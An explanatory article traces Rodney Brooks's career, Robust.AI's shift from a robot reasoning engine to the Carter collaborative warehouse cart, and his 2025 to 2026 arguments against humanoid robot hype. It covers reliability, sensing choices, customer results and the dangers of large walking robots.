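# Robust.AI and Rodney Brooks's skepticism about AI hype and robot autonomy

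## How Brooks came to build a warehouse cart, 2019 to 2022

Robust.AI is a California company that makes Carter, a self-driving cart for warehouses and factories. Carter carries goods for the people who pick them off the shelves, and any of them can grab its handlebar and move it elsewhere. Rodney Brooks, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, is an Australian-born roboticist who spent 26 years on the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and helped start iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

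Brooks is also one of the best-known skeptics in robotics. He argues that AI and robots reach ordinary use far more slowly than their promoters claim, and since January 2018 he has backed this argument with a list of dated predictions that he reviews every New Year's Day. He also believes that a robot should leave the people around it in charge. Robust.AI's warehouse cart, Carter, seems to reflect that belief, since it gives way to a hand on its handlebar. But the company began in 2019 with a plan to sell reasoning software for other companies' robots, and it took three years to get to Carter.

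### Insects, vacuum cleaners and factory arms

Brooks earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981 and joined MIT in 1984, according to Edge's *Rodney A. Brooks*. In many robots of that period, cameras took in the scene, a program built a full internal model of it, and a planner searched the model for a course of action before the motors turned. This was very slow on the computers of the day, and the model went out of date as soon as anything moved. Brooks found another approach by watching insects. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* recounts that he noticed they had very little brainpower but were far more capable than his robots.

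His answer, behavior-based control, replaces the full model with many small rules, each tying a sensor reading fairly directly to a movement. A robot might back away from anything close, otherwise follow the wall, and otherwise wander. The rules all run at once, and the designer decides in advance which one takes priority when two conflict. Many other people developed the idea into the "behavior trees" that, according to Obvious' *Rodney Brooks*, now power most video games.

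Around 1990 Brooks founded iRobot with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner. *iRobot* (Eng, 2014) tells their joint history. Brooks counts 14 failed business models before 2002. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Rodney Brooks* (2021), he described how the company then developed the Roomba. The team wanted it to retail at $200, when a rival from Electrolux cost 2,000 euros, and that left about 50 cents for computation. Brooks visited small chip firms in Taiwan until he found a processor with 512 bytes of memory. That is too little to hold much of a world model, so the insect approach's low computing needs mattered commercially as well as scientifically. iRobot built 70,000 Roombas for the first Christmas, three times what its board had approved, and sold them all.

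iRobot's military robots also gave Brooks reason to prefer deployed machines to impressive demonstrations, a preference that goes back to at least 2011. By then iRobot had about 6,500 of these robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, where soldiers drove them remotely to deal with roadside bombs. When the Fukushima nuclear plant failed that March, iRobot sent robots to help shut it down. Brooks says they could help because of nine years of hard use in the field, while Honda's walking robot, which had drawn the publicity, "couldn't do a thing" at the plant.

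In 2021 Brooks said that iRobot's house-cleaning robots numbered well over 30 million, but that the company had still not found a second home product to match the Roomba. iRobot was bankrupt by February 2026, about 15 years after he left its board (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*).

Brooks started Rethink Robotics in 2008. At the time, factory robot arms worked inside cages for safety, and programming one took a specialist. He wanted an arm that people could safely stand beside and that a factory worker could teach by showing it the job. He set a price target of $3,000. At that price, he reasoned, he could sell to businesses that had never owned a robot arm and would not compare his with others.

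The plan failed because of a gearbox. The prototypes had plastic gears, with springy joints that let the arm feel how hard it was pressing. Plastic gears turn a little unevenly, which made the force hard to control. One engineer promised a metal replacement in six weeks, but it took two years. The price rose, the chief executive of the time insisted on two arms, and the first product, Baxter, came out at $25,000. Only factories that already had robot arms would consider such a machine, and they wanted it to return to the same point within a tenth of a millimeter every time, as their other arms did. Brooks kept telling them they did not need this, because an arm that senses force can fit a part into a corner the way a person does, by sliding it along until it touches and then pushing it into place. He could not convince them. Rethink went on to build a more precise one-armed robot at $35,000,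 but its new gearbox brought back the uneven motion and took up another two years.

Rethink closed in October 2018 after losing $150 million of capital, and blamed weak sales. Brooks says that every group that wanted to buy the company had Chinese money in it, and that the bankers kept concluding the US committee on foreign investment would not allow the deal. Once the cash was gone, he says, one of the last two bidders bought the assets for a thirtieth of what it had offered a week before. Heater reports in *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots* that by most accounts Rethink was ahead of its time. Brooks's own explanation is harsher and probably more instructive. He says he let colleagues talk him out of the cheap robot, so he ended up selling to the wrong customers.

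### What a mobile robot has to do

Rethink's arms worked at a fixed spot, but a robot that drives around a building has more to do. It must sense its surroundings, work out where it is, choose a route, keep clear of people, and respond sensibly when it can't follow that route.

Robots have trouble working out where they are indoors. Satellite signals are poor there, and a robot that only counts the turns of its wheels drifts further off with every meter. The standard remedy is simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM, in which the robot builds a map from what it senses while estimating its own position on that map. Brooks published an early paper on the problem in 1985. Its lasting idea was loop closing. When the robot returns to a place it has already mapped, the software matches the two views and uses the match to correct the accumulated error. Brooks said in Om Malik's interview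 *iRobot Founder* that his method for merging uncertain observations was "actually quite terrible," and someone else improved on it within a year. Hundreds of papers a year followed in the 1990s. Robots long relied on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Computers have only recently become powerful enough for visual SLAM, which uses cameras. Brooks considers it normal for a good idea to wait decades for the other technology it needs.

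A robot working near people needs to do more than stop in time. In the 2021 podcast, Brooks described a self-driving Cruise car that turned a corner by his home in San Francisco and stopped across a crosswalk. A woman was standing two feet away, trying to get into her locked car. Brooks could tell at a glance that she was not about to step out, but the Cruise car stayed where it was, and a man with a stroller had to go around it through the intersection. Although the car avoided a collision, it made the street less safe. A warehouse cart faces a milder form of the same problem. Brooks told Malik that if a person is standing in the aisle, Carter waits or tries to go around, since people move. If the obstacle is a pallet, which will not move, the cart turns back and reports the aisle as blocked.

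Autonomy comes in degrees. A person may steer a robot from a distance the whole time. Older factory vehicles drive themselves, but only along tracks or floor markers. An autonomous mobile robot finds its way without them, though it may still depend on remote operation, in which people elsewhere watch it and tell it what to do when it is stuck. A robot can also share control with a person beside it, driving itself until that person takes over. A robot that needs less human involvement is not necessarily more advanced. A cart that works in a crowd and yields to anyone who grabs it may have to interpret human behavior better than a vehicle that drives alone behind a fence.

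### The common-sense engine

After Rethink, Brooks said he would never start another company, but within a year he had co-founded Robust.AI. *Teaching bots how the world works* (Axios, 2019) first reported the company on June 5, 2019, and *Robust AI building common sense toolbox for robots* (Crowe, 2019) gave the details a week later. The chief executive was Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist and a prominent critic of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on examples. Brooks was chief technology officer. Anthony Jules, who had co-founded the consulting firm Sapient and worked at Redwood Robotics, ran operations. The other founders were Henrik Christensen, a robotics professor at the University of California San Diego, and Mohamed Amer of the research institute SRI International.

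There are two accounts of how Robust.AI started, and both can be true. Marcus told Crowe that while writing a book on the limits of AI, he saw robotics as the place to attack the hard problems of cognitive science and went straight to Brooks, with whom he had "bonded over our skepticism over AI." *Helping robots fit into the human workplace* (Winn, 2026) instead begins with Brooks and Jules, who had known each other slightly at MIT in the 1990s. Brooks ran into Jules at a conference in 2019 and said he was thinking of starting a robotics software company that would make something like a video game engine for training robots. Game studios license engines to avoid writing their own graphics and physics software, and the founders wanted robot makers to license a "cognitive engine" in much the same way.

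The founders said robots lacked common sense. In a job posting that The Next Web (2019) reproduced, the company described current robots as confined to controlled environments and "poorly equipped to deal with the unexpected," and promised a platform that would make them "genuinely autonomous." Christensen gave Crowe the example of a neural network that cannot tell whether an object is a bed or a couch. A system that stores the fact that beds belong in bedrooms can decide by checking which room the object is in. To supply such facts, the company planned to combine deep learning with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write knowledge as explicit statements and rules.

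The couch example is now a weak argument for hand-written knowledge, because neural networks trained on enough pictures and text learn that sort of association by themselves. The complaint about brittleness in changing surroundings was the stronger part of the pitch, and it did not depend on Marcus's side winning the argument over methods.

The founders had a method but did not yet have a customer. Christensen said construction, last-mile delivery and manufacturing made sense as markets, and the job posting added warehouses and homes. Construction came first in both lists, but Christensen said the founders were still talking with many firms about where to begin. They hoped to have a prototype within 12 months.

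### From disinfection to warehouses

The pandemic arrived first. Winn reports that it pushed the founders toward robots that could disinfect surfaces on their own. Such a machine has to find its way around a room, so the detour presumably drew the company into navigation, which Christensen had meant to leave to others. ("There are lots of folks working on navigation and gripping," he had said in 2019.)

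Robust.AI's public pitch hardly changed. In October 2020 the company announced a $15 million funding round, which brought its total to $22.5 million (The Robot Report, *Robust.AI closes Series A funding to continue developing cognitive engine for robots*, 2020). It still featured the engine in the title of its announcement, *Robust.AI Raises 22.5 Million to Build the World’s First Industrial Grade Cognitive Engine for Robotics*. Marcus, still chief executive, said in AIwire (2020) that AI that relies heavily on deep learning "often fails in the real world."

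Marcus's departure is hard to date exactly. He was no longer chief executive by June 21, 2022, when the company announced that Jules was moving into the role. An undated biography, Aspen Digital's *Gary Marcus*, calls him founder and executive chairman, so he may have held that position before leaving. In May 2023 a TechCrunch interviewer asked him whether everyone who understood AI was already working for a company, and he answered, "I'm not." That suggests he had left by then, although the question concerned AI companies in general and he did not mention Robust.AI.

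Brooks remained publicly skeptical while the plans changed. From mid-2021 to mid-2022 he wrote 12 monthly columns for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. On his own list, he sums up one of them as "Everyone is misjudging how far along AI is."

### Grace and Carter

*Robust.AI Unveils Software Suite Grace™ & Hardware Product Carter™* (June 2022) introduced a product that the company had hardly hinted at in 2019. Grace was software for running a warehouse where people and robots share the work. It divided tasks between them and adjusted the division as conditions changed. It used cameras to map the warehouse, locate the robots, and recognize objects and people. A manager could set up the behavior of a whole fleet through a visual interface, without writing code.

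Carter, the robot to go with it, was still only a concept. It looked like the dolly in a home improvement store, with a motorized base, a touchscreen above the handlebar, and a mast of cameras. The software tried to infer what people were doing from their posture and movement. A worker could take manual control by grabbing the handlebar, even while the cart was driving. The company called it a "collaborative mobile robot," to distinguish it from autonomous mobile robots that merely operate near people. In an interview the following week, Brooks compared it to a service dog because it obeys, is there to help, and lets its user change how it behaves. He also said the aim was to have robots work for people "rather than the other way around."

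The founders had planned to license software to robot makers, but three years later the company was designing a robot itself. Navigation, which they had expected other companies to handle, was now a large part of the product. The word "cognitive" does not appear in the 2022 announcement, though part of the common-sense idea survived in a modest form. Brooks has since explained to Malik that Carter recognizes ladders and stays away from them, because a ladder probably has a person on it. He calls this "simple intelligence, which is what we can do today and make reliable."

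The company gave mostly commercial and practical reasons. According to the announcement, it had found while developing Grace that existing mobile robots were slow to build, deploy and adopt, so it decided to build its own hardware. It said it chose warehouses because more than 80 percent of them had no automation and could not find enough workers. Neither the announcement nor Brooks's remarks that month explained what had happened to the general reasoning engine. Perhaps it proved too hard, or perhaps nobody wanted to buy it, but an outsider cannot tell. A technical failure would have been direct evidence for Brooks's view that such things take far longer than people expect, including, in this case, Brooks himself.

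The choice of market resembles Brooks's original plan for Rethink, which was to sell to people who had no robots yet. Brooks told Malik that his companies "have always been about letting the person still have control," from the handle on the Roomba to the arms that workers taught by demonstration to the handlebar on the cart. This describes the products fairly but leaves out the 2019 plan, in which the founders promised "collaborative" robots but put their effort into making them think for themselves.

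Matt Beane, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had consulted for Robust.AI, thought Carter might suit companies unable to rebuild their operations around conventional automation. But he warned that the return on human-robot teamwork is tricky to measure. Bilge Mutlu of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whose experiments had shown that working with robots can raise productivity, said that it does not always do so and that "the science is not quite there." Robust.AI was still talking with possible hardware partners and early customers.

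## Carter's design and its record with customers, 2023 to 2026

Robust.AI took about two years to turn the 2022 concept into a product. By February 2024, DHL Supply Chain, which runs warehouses for other companies, was testing early carts, according to Robotics 24/7's *Robust.AI Profile*. The production model, Carter Pro, came out that October. Brooks explained the thinking behind the cart in a talk on September 17, 2025, called *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* and subtitled "Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient." He made the same complaint in an interview excerpted in FlowingData's *iRobot founder with a practical view of AI and robotics* (2025), saying that "the flashy demo doesn't deal with the real environment."

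Brooks built the talk around three laws of robotics, which he had first published at the end of July 2024, by the account of Wladawsky-Berger (2024):

1. A robot's appearance makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is. The robot has to keep that promise, or slightly exceed it, or people will not accept it.
2. Robots that share a space with people must not take away those people's agency, particularly when the robots are failing, as they sometimes will.
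3. A technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after the first lab demonstrations before it is cheap and works 99.9 percent of the time. Each further nine takes ten more years.

The laws concern products that people pay for. Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* that graduate students in a lab will do everything they can to get a robot through its demonstration, while a customer has nobody to do that. He presents the laws as lessons from almost five decades of work and offers no data set to support them. He also helped design Carter while he held these views, so Carter's fit with the laws doesn't show that they are right, and sales would be better evidence.

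### A cart that looks like a cart

Brooks cites the Roomba as a robot whose appearance matches its abilities. It is a flat disk with a handle, so it looks like something that cleans floors and that people can pick up, and nobody expects it to climb stairs or wash windows. He warns that a more glamorous shape may attract investors but will disappoint customers, who then won't buy again.

Carter looks like a warehouse cart. In *Robust AI's Carter Pro robot is designed to work*, Heater described a visit to the company's demonstration warehouse in November 2024. He first noticed the shelving, standard off-the-shelf wire frames that anyone who has worked in a warehouse would recognize. Carter Pro is 1.4 meters long and 1.94 meters high, carries up to 100 kilograms and runs for 18 hours, according to Robotics 24/7's *Robust.AI launches new Carter Pro collaborative mobile robot*. It has no arms,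 so pickers take the boxes off the shelves.

Ordinary parts also save money. In *Tips For Building and Deploying Robots*, Brooks advises using the motors and battery cells that other industries already buy by the million, because a startup that ships a few robots a month has no power over its suppliers. In the 2025 talk he said the smartphone industry had produced cheap cameras and motion sensors, and the electric scooter industry had produced strong motors that fit inside a wheel.

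Brooks is just as strict about not requiring customers to change their buildings. Nobody at his companies may say "the customer can just" do something. People outside Robust.AI have suggested rubber floors, floors that charge the robots, radio beacons, and QR codes on every pillar, all of which would make Carter's job easier. Brooks turned them down because customers would have to pay for the installation and wait for it, and would find the purchase harder to approve. Warehouses have already made some useful changes for their human workers, installing Wi-Fi for barcode scanners, smooth floors for hand-pushed carts, and good lighting.

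### Control over the cart and control over the work

Brooks takes his examples of lost agency from hospitals and streets. A robot that hauls away dirty sheets should save nurses time, but if it doesn't move aside in an emergency, it can block a gurney carrying a critically ill patient. In San Francisco, driverless cars drove into fire scenes they couldn't navigate and stopped, sometimes on top of the hoses. Firefighters can talk to a human driver or pressure one, but they could neither move these cars nor communicate with them.

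Carter's handlebar is there to prevent this. Robust.AI announced in *Collaborative Productivity within Reach* (2024) that Carter Pro would sense force in its handlebar and across its whole body. The cart adjusts its motion to match a worker's push, so the worker can steer it with one hand. Its holonomic drive also lets it slide sideways out of someone's path, whereas an ordinary motorized cart has to turn first. Winn adds that people can cut in front of it or direct it with gestures. No one has to find a supervisor or call the company first.

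This gives workers control over where the cart goes, but much less over the work itself. During picking, a screen on the cart tells the worker which item to fetch, and a light shows which container to put it in. Robust.AI and its customers usually judge the result by units or order lines per hour, Jules said in Automated Warehouse's *Robust.AI expands Carter robot capabilities, adds investors*. *Should robotic design follow these three laws?*, a World Economic Forum article by one of Brooks's colleagues, proposes separate design rules, under which a robot should never make workers feel rushed or like cogs in a machine. That is a good rule, but a customer who pays for units per hour has a reason to want workers rushed.

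The company's next product could intensify the conflict. In August 2026 Robust.AI said it would launch a platform later that year to turn the carts' camera and transaction data into advice for managers, including where and how to use labor better. Jules said the data cover the building's layout and how people and robots interact. Brooks's examples are all of robots that get in people's way. Carter seems to do well by that standard, but a picker with full control of the cart could still have very little say over the pace of the shift.

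### Reliability and the software stack

To illustrate the law about reliability with numbers, suppose the carts in one warehouse perform 1,000 tasks a day (an invented figure), each task has the same chance *p* of success, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The average number of failures per day is 1,000 × (1 − *p*), and the chance of a day with no failures is *p* to the power of 1,000.

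| Success rate | Average failures per day | Chance of a day without failures | Time since lab demonstration, by Brooks's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | about 1 in 23,000 | under 10 years |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 10 years or more |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 20 years or more |

A robot that works 99 percent of the time would look good in a video, but in this warehouse it would fail ten times a day. If those failures were independent, the staff could expect a day without one about once every 63 years. Real failures tend to cluster, since glare in one aisle will affect every cart that drives down it.

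Carter's handlebar probably makes somewhat more frequent failures acceptable, because the disruption each failure causes matters as well as the number of failures. Ten a day may be tolerable if a picker can push the stuck cart aside in five seconds, but even one may be too many if everyone has to wait for a technician. Brooks would not want to rely on the handlebar, though. He says that if a customer ever feels the need to press a robot's emergency stop, the people who built and sold it have failed.

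Brooks bases the ten-year figure on having "rarely seen" a younger technology make it into a deployed robot, which is a weaker claim than the law. He gives no evidence in the essay for the extra decade per nine. The law does explain how he chose Carter's technologies. In the talk, he listed techniques he considers ready for use and roughly when each matured. He dated path planning on a flat map to 20 years ago, steering among moving obstacles to the last ten years, tracking whole-body human movement to the last five, and automatic map-making from camera images to the last three. Robust.AI emphasizes the last two when it sells Carter, so the cart is less conservative than the law might suggest.

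Brooks also showed how the software fits together. The bottom layer connects perception to quick reactions, as in his insect-inspired robots of the 1980s. Above it, planners on the cart choose and revise its route, carry out the task and report back. The next layer divides the warehouse's work into missions for individual carts and handles failures the lower layers can't fix. Site managers work through a web page, and the customer's business systems sit at the top. If a pallet blocks an aisle, the reactive layer keeps the cart from hitting it, the planner looks for another route, and the mission layer can reassign the job if there isn't one. Jules told Automated Warehouse that each cart carries enough information to make its own decisions, so it can keep working when the Wi-Fi drops.

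Several of these layers draw on what Brooks calls an "ontological mess of knowledge." It includes geometry, simple physics, maps of the immediate surroundings, categories learned by neural networks, and rules for handling particular objects and situations. This knowledge, shown as one box in a diagram, seems to be what remains of the 2019 cognitive engine.

Carter's methods are a similar mixture. The robot relies on control theory and on Kalman filters, a technique from around 1960 that combines noisy sensor readings with a prediction of what they should be. It also uses neural networks to sharpen depth perception, label images and recognize what people are doing. Brooks's list of the company's tools does not include large language models. He placed spoken conversation with mobile robots, which would use them, among the capabilities still "coming along."

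### Cameras instead of lidar

Carter finds its position by visual SLAM. Jules says it has eight cameras, and Brooks describes stereo vision in four directions, which suggests four pairs. Each pair works roughly like two eyes. A point in the scene appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the size of that shift gives its distance:

distance = (focal length × gap between the cameras) ÷ shift

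A point that shifts half as much is twice as far away. The method depends on matching visible detail between the images, so a blank wall or a strong reflection can make it fail. Carter's cameras cover the area from the floor to a height of seven feet, and the software matches their images against the stored map. According to Brooks, a cart can work out its position to within 5 centimeters, ten times a second, and the company mapped 258,000 square feet in three hours. The computer that does this weighs about a pound and uses less power than the motors and displays. All the carts in a fleet can send updates to the same central map.

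Accuracy of five centimeters is good enough for a cart that people walk up to, but it's not exceptional. ABB's *Smart Navigation Made Simple* advertises visual SLAM accurate to 5 millimeters at best, depending on the robot and the surroundings. Both figures come from the sellers, and they may not measure the same thing.

Price is a large part of the case against lidar, and the rest is object recognition. Jules argues that lidar only finds free space, while cameras can tell a person from a box or a shelf, which Carter must do to wait for people but not for pallets. The comparison is a little unfair, because a robot can carry both sensors. ABI Research's *Three predictions for mobile robotics*, from around 2020, called that combination the preferred method in commercial mobile robots. The stronger argument is that a robot working among people needs cameras anyway. If they can also handle navigation,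 lidar is an extra expense, and the processors that find the cart's position can use their spare capacity to recognize people.

Brooks overstates how new this is. In a line that Robust.AI reprints in *Finding the Right Robot*, he claims that all autonomous mobile robots deployed in 2020 relied on lidar and none used vision alone. Yet ABI Research reported at about that time that Seegrid, an early adopter of stereo cameras, had close to 1,000 driverless forklifts and pallet stackers in the United States. Perhaps Brooks doesn't count those as autonomous mobile robots, or perhaps they had other sensors too. His former company's experience is also a warning, since its camera-based Roombas eventually lost out to Chinese vacuum cleaners that used lasers, as Deccan Herald notes.

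In 2026 Robust.AI moved away from relying on cameras alone. It had been working with Aptiv, a large industrial technology supplier, since November 2025, when Aptiv described a sensor that pairs a surround-view camera with very short-range radar. On June 23 the two companies announced in *Robust.AI Selects Aptiv Perception, Powered by PULSE™, for its Gen 3 Carter™* (2026) that the third-generation Carter would use this sensor. They said dust, glare, moisture and reflective surfaces can degrade conventional perception.

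Carter will keep visual SLAM, and the announcement doesn't mention lidar, so the argument about cost and meaning mostly still holds. But Carter will no longer rely on cameras alone. Radar will help detect obstacles close to the cart, where a mistake could hurt someone. Aptiv is seeking certification for the sensor at Performance Level d, the second-highest of five grades in an international standard for safety-related controls, but had not yet received it in June. Brooks would presumably see adding radar as an ordinary step from one nine of reliability to the next, but it does mean that the "pure vision" he was promoting not long before was only a stage in Carter's development.

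### What the customers got

Most of the dates below come from Robust.AI's list, *Press Releases*. Some details come from DHL's announcement about Mexico and the trade coverage collected in *Robust.AI in the News*.

| Date | Partner | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DHL Supply Chain | Partnership, beginning with a pilot |
| April 2025 | DHL, Las Vegas | Productivity gain of more than 60% |
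| May 2025 | Foxconn | Manufacturing partnership to increase production |
| November 2025 | Saddle Creek Logistics | Deployment in Charlotte, North Carolina |
| December 2025 | DHL, Mexico | Five-year alliance, starting with 15 carts |
| July 2026 | ShipLab, California | Pilot moving containers to the packing stations |
| July 2026 | O'Neill Logistics | Plan for 24 carts at sites in New Jersey and Georgia |

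DHL is a demanding customer to start with. It tests many robots, and only a small fraction pass, according to The Robot Report's *RBR50 Spotlight* (2024). DHL also uses mobile robots from Locus Robotics, so it could compare Carter with those.

Robust.AI cites the Las Vegas figure most often, but it's hard to know exactly what it measures. The company announced it in *Robust.AI Expands Carter’s Collaborative Robotics Capabilities to Power Multi-Function Warehouse Automation* (2025) as a gain over DHL's "existing picking operations," dating it to the first weeks in the subheading but to the first day in the text. Robust.AI didn't give the picking rates before or after, the number of workers or the length of time measured. Jules's remark about contracts suggests that the measure was units or lines per hour. The following month, in slides for DHL's innovation center titled *Collaborative productivity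 is within reach* (2025), the company advertised gains of 50 percent at highly optimized sites and "2-3x" at less optimized ones. Jules described Las Vegas as already efficient, so its 60 percent gain is at least compatible with the 50 percent figure. The company named no site for the "2-3x" figure.

All of these numbers come from Robust.AI. Sally Miller, DHL Supply Chain's chief information officer, praised Carter Pro at its launch but gave no figure. An independent test would need to separate the robot's effect from that of the lights, the screen and the new way of grouping orders, which might speed up picking even on carts that people push by hand. Beane's 2022 warning about measurement applies here.

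If the 60 percent figure is right, a warehouse with the same number of orders would need 37.5 percent fewer hours of picking, which also complicates the company's slogan that robots should "empower people, not replace them." Whether anyone loses a job depends on whether orders grow and whether the warehouse was already short of workers.

The payment terms are a better reason to take the claims seriously. Robust.AI rents out its carts, normally on three-year contracts, and says that customers start paying only once the system meets agreed targets. ShipLab's chief executive, Jake Brenner, confirmed this for his own company in Robotics 24/7's *Robust.AI announces deployment at e-commerce fulfillment provider ShipLab* (2026), saying "we only pay when the system delivers." Customers on these terms have good reason to check the numbers, although the targets could be well below 60 percent. DHL's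 decision to take Carter to Mexico after using it in the United States is also some evidence for the claims.

There is much less evidence of what workers think. Jules says that workers ask, "Can I have a turn?" Robust.AI has also published one anonymous comment, that automation finally feels as if it is working "with us—not at us." The people Heater watched moving Carter by hand were Robust.AI's own employees. This is weak evidence for the company's main claim, that workers like being in control of its robot. A survey at a single customer's site would be stronger evidence.

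### The hundredth cart

On August 17, 2026, Robust.AI announced in *Robust.AI Appoints Marin Tchakarov CEO as Orders for Carter Mobile Robot Soar* (2026) that it had deployed more than 100 carts and was doubling deployments every six months. Brooks told Heater that the company had shipped more than that and would put the other carts to work within 30 days. He cares about the difference between shipping a robot and deploying it. His test for a real deployment is whether customers call at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to ask what is going on, because that means they depend on the robots around the clock. Robust.AI had received one such call.

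A fleet of 100 Carters is small four years after the company unveiled the concept. iRobot's first batch of Roombas was about 700 times as large, and Seegrid had nearly ten times as many vehicles around 2020. If the fleet doubles every six months, it will reach 1,000 in about the spring of 2028 and 10,000 near the end of 2029. But fast growth is easy from a low base, and Brooks says each step of growth requires more people who live near customers and can answer calls and make repairs.

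He gave this as one reason for the change of chief executive. Tchakarov had run two warehouse robotics companies, Kindred Systems and Fox Robotics, and larger firms then bought both. Jules became chief innovation officer. Brooks told Heater that he and Jules are technical people who spend their free time on technical things, and that the board wanted someone who would spend it on customers. This fits what he has long said about business. In LTSE's *Curated conversations*, he insists that a company without a customer is not a business.

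Jules was already busy with coding agents, AI systems that write software largely by themselves. Brooks said the whole company had "pivoted quickly over the last few months as coding agents have gotten real." That is much faster than his law allows for robots, which, unlike coding agents, have to deal with glare, dust and pallets in the aisle.

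## Brooks against humanoid robots and hidden remote operators, 2025 and 2026

When Robust.AI sought funding to build more carts, some investors asked why it bothered with wheels. By Brooks's account, they thought everyone knew that robots with two legs and two arms would take over most human jobs within two years. Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992, and he thinks these investors are badly wrong. He told the story in September 2025 in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, his longest argument on the subject.

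Humanoid robots are appealing because they could, in principle, do any manual job without changes to the workplace. Brooks accepts this reasoning but argues that such a robot would need hands about as good as a person's, which no robot has. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. He says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

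Brooks had already explained these high expectations in a May 2025 essay, *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*. By his law about appearances, people expect a robot with a human shape to have human abilities, just as they assume that a chatbot that writes fluently can reason. He also doubts that humanoids will get cheaper the way computers did, as promoters expect. Chips became cheap because engineers could halve the current in a circuit about 22 times, a factor of 4 million, and the circuit still worked. A robot can't be scaled down that far because it still has to lift boxes. Brooks guesses that today's machines are at most four times bigger than they need to be, so he would expect prices to fall by a factor of four at best.

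### Learning from video

Several companies hope to make robot hands dexterous through end-to-end learning. They record people at work and train a neural network on the recordings to turn what a robot senses into movements. In 2025 the startup Figure planned to train its robots on first-person video, and Tesla had workers wear five cameras while they did jobs like folding T-shirts.

End-to-end learning had already transformed speech recognition, image labeling and text generation. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered:

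- **Speech.** Software typically cuts the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineers, who had to compress calls while keeping them intelligible.
- **Images.** The network receives the pixels in their original grid, and its first layers look for the same small patterns everywhere, so it can recognize a cat in any corner. Kunihiko Fukushima modeled this structure on studies of the brains of cats and monkeys.
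- **Text.** A program splits the text into words and parts of words, about 50,000 different ones for English. It then turns each into a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3), so that pieces with similar uses have similar numbers.

People have long recorded sounds, pictures and words, but nobody can record what a hand feels and play it back to another hand. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and its muscles and tendons also sense force. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anesthetic, and she fumbles and takes four times as long. Video of her fingers moving doesn't capture the pressure and slipping that she responds to.

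Some developers instead record a person operating the robot remotely. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, points out that the operator usually can't feel forces at the robot's wrists, can do little more with its fingers than open and close them, and gets no sense of touch. He estimates the precision at 1 to 3 centimeters, which is enough to fold a towel.

Brooks also thinks the companies are teaching their systems the wrong thing. The systems learn a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings directly to the next action, while people seem to follow a plan with several steps and adjust it by touch.

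Language models are the most awkward case for Brooks. He admits that they became fluent without the physical experience everyone had thought necessary. One of his readers asked whether enough video might similarly make up for missing touch. It might, but the text used to train language models was already on the internet, and nobody has a comparable store of data on skilled use of the hands.

The match videos are also weaker evidence than they look. A manipulation researcher who signed himself Oliver commented that the woman had relied on touch all her life, yet needed only 20 seconds to find a way to manage without it. He added that his group's robot hands, made of flexible materials that mold to an object, handle things robustly without sensing. He still agrees with Brooks's conclusion. If he is right about the hands, such materials could replace some of the missing touch data, but someone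 would still have to design them.

The essay is about today's humanoids, and Brooks doesn't think the problem is impossible to solve. He praises an MIT project in which a person wears a rig with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimeters from their own. The person's fingers drive the robot's fingers, and sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. He suspects the big companies would make faster progress by giving a fifth of their current spending to universities.

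### Why a falling robot is dangerous

People walk on springy legs that store energy in the tendons and reuse it at the next step. Current humanoids are stiff, and when they start to tip, powerful motors pump in energy to keep them upright. Normally the legs get rid of that energy by pushing against the ground. If the robot falls anyway, its legs can swing fast through the air and hit anyone in the way. Cutting the power doesn't stop a metal leg that is already moving. Pressing an emergency stop button can also cause a fall, because the robot needs power to balance.

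Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters away from a full-size walking robot. A few years ago he was too close to a Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, when it fell over, and he says he hasn't dared go near a walking one since.

Small humanoids seem safe enough, and Brooks warns against assuming that larger ones will be too. If a robot doubles in height, width and depth, its mass goes up by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. He concludes that the energy goes up 8 times as well. However, he gets there from force = mass × acceleration, which gives the force. The energy also depends on the distance over which the force acts, and that doubles too. For a robot that topples over,

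energy released = mass × gravity × height of the center of mass

so the energy goes up by 8 × 2 = 16.

| Increase in every dimension | Mass | Energy, by Brooks's figure | Energy released in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 3.4 times | 5.1 times |
| 2 times | 8 times | 8 times | 16 times |

Suppose a robot weighs 72 kilograms and its center of mass is 90 centimeters above the ground. If it falls flat, it releases about 635 joules, roughly 16 times the 40 or so released by an exact half-size copy. Brooks's factor of 8 would be right if both robots hit the ground at the same speed, but the taller one falls further and lands faster. The larger factor strengthens his warning. Brooks does say the true figure would be above 8, because a bigger robot needs disproportionately thick legs.

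A commenter who seems to work on Digit replied that Agility has been open about the problem. For now the robot works in an area physically separated from people, which is normal for industrial robots. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that can safely leave that area, which would mean about September 2027. Brooks answered, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not."

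### The prediction to 2036

Brooks's formal prediction covers 2026 through 2035. He repeats in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of deployed robots will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He also predicts that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be close to people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems for them.

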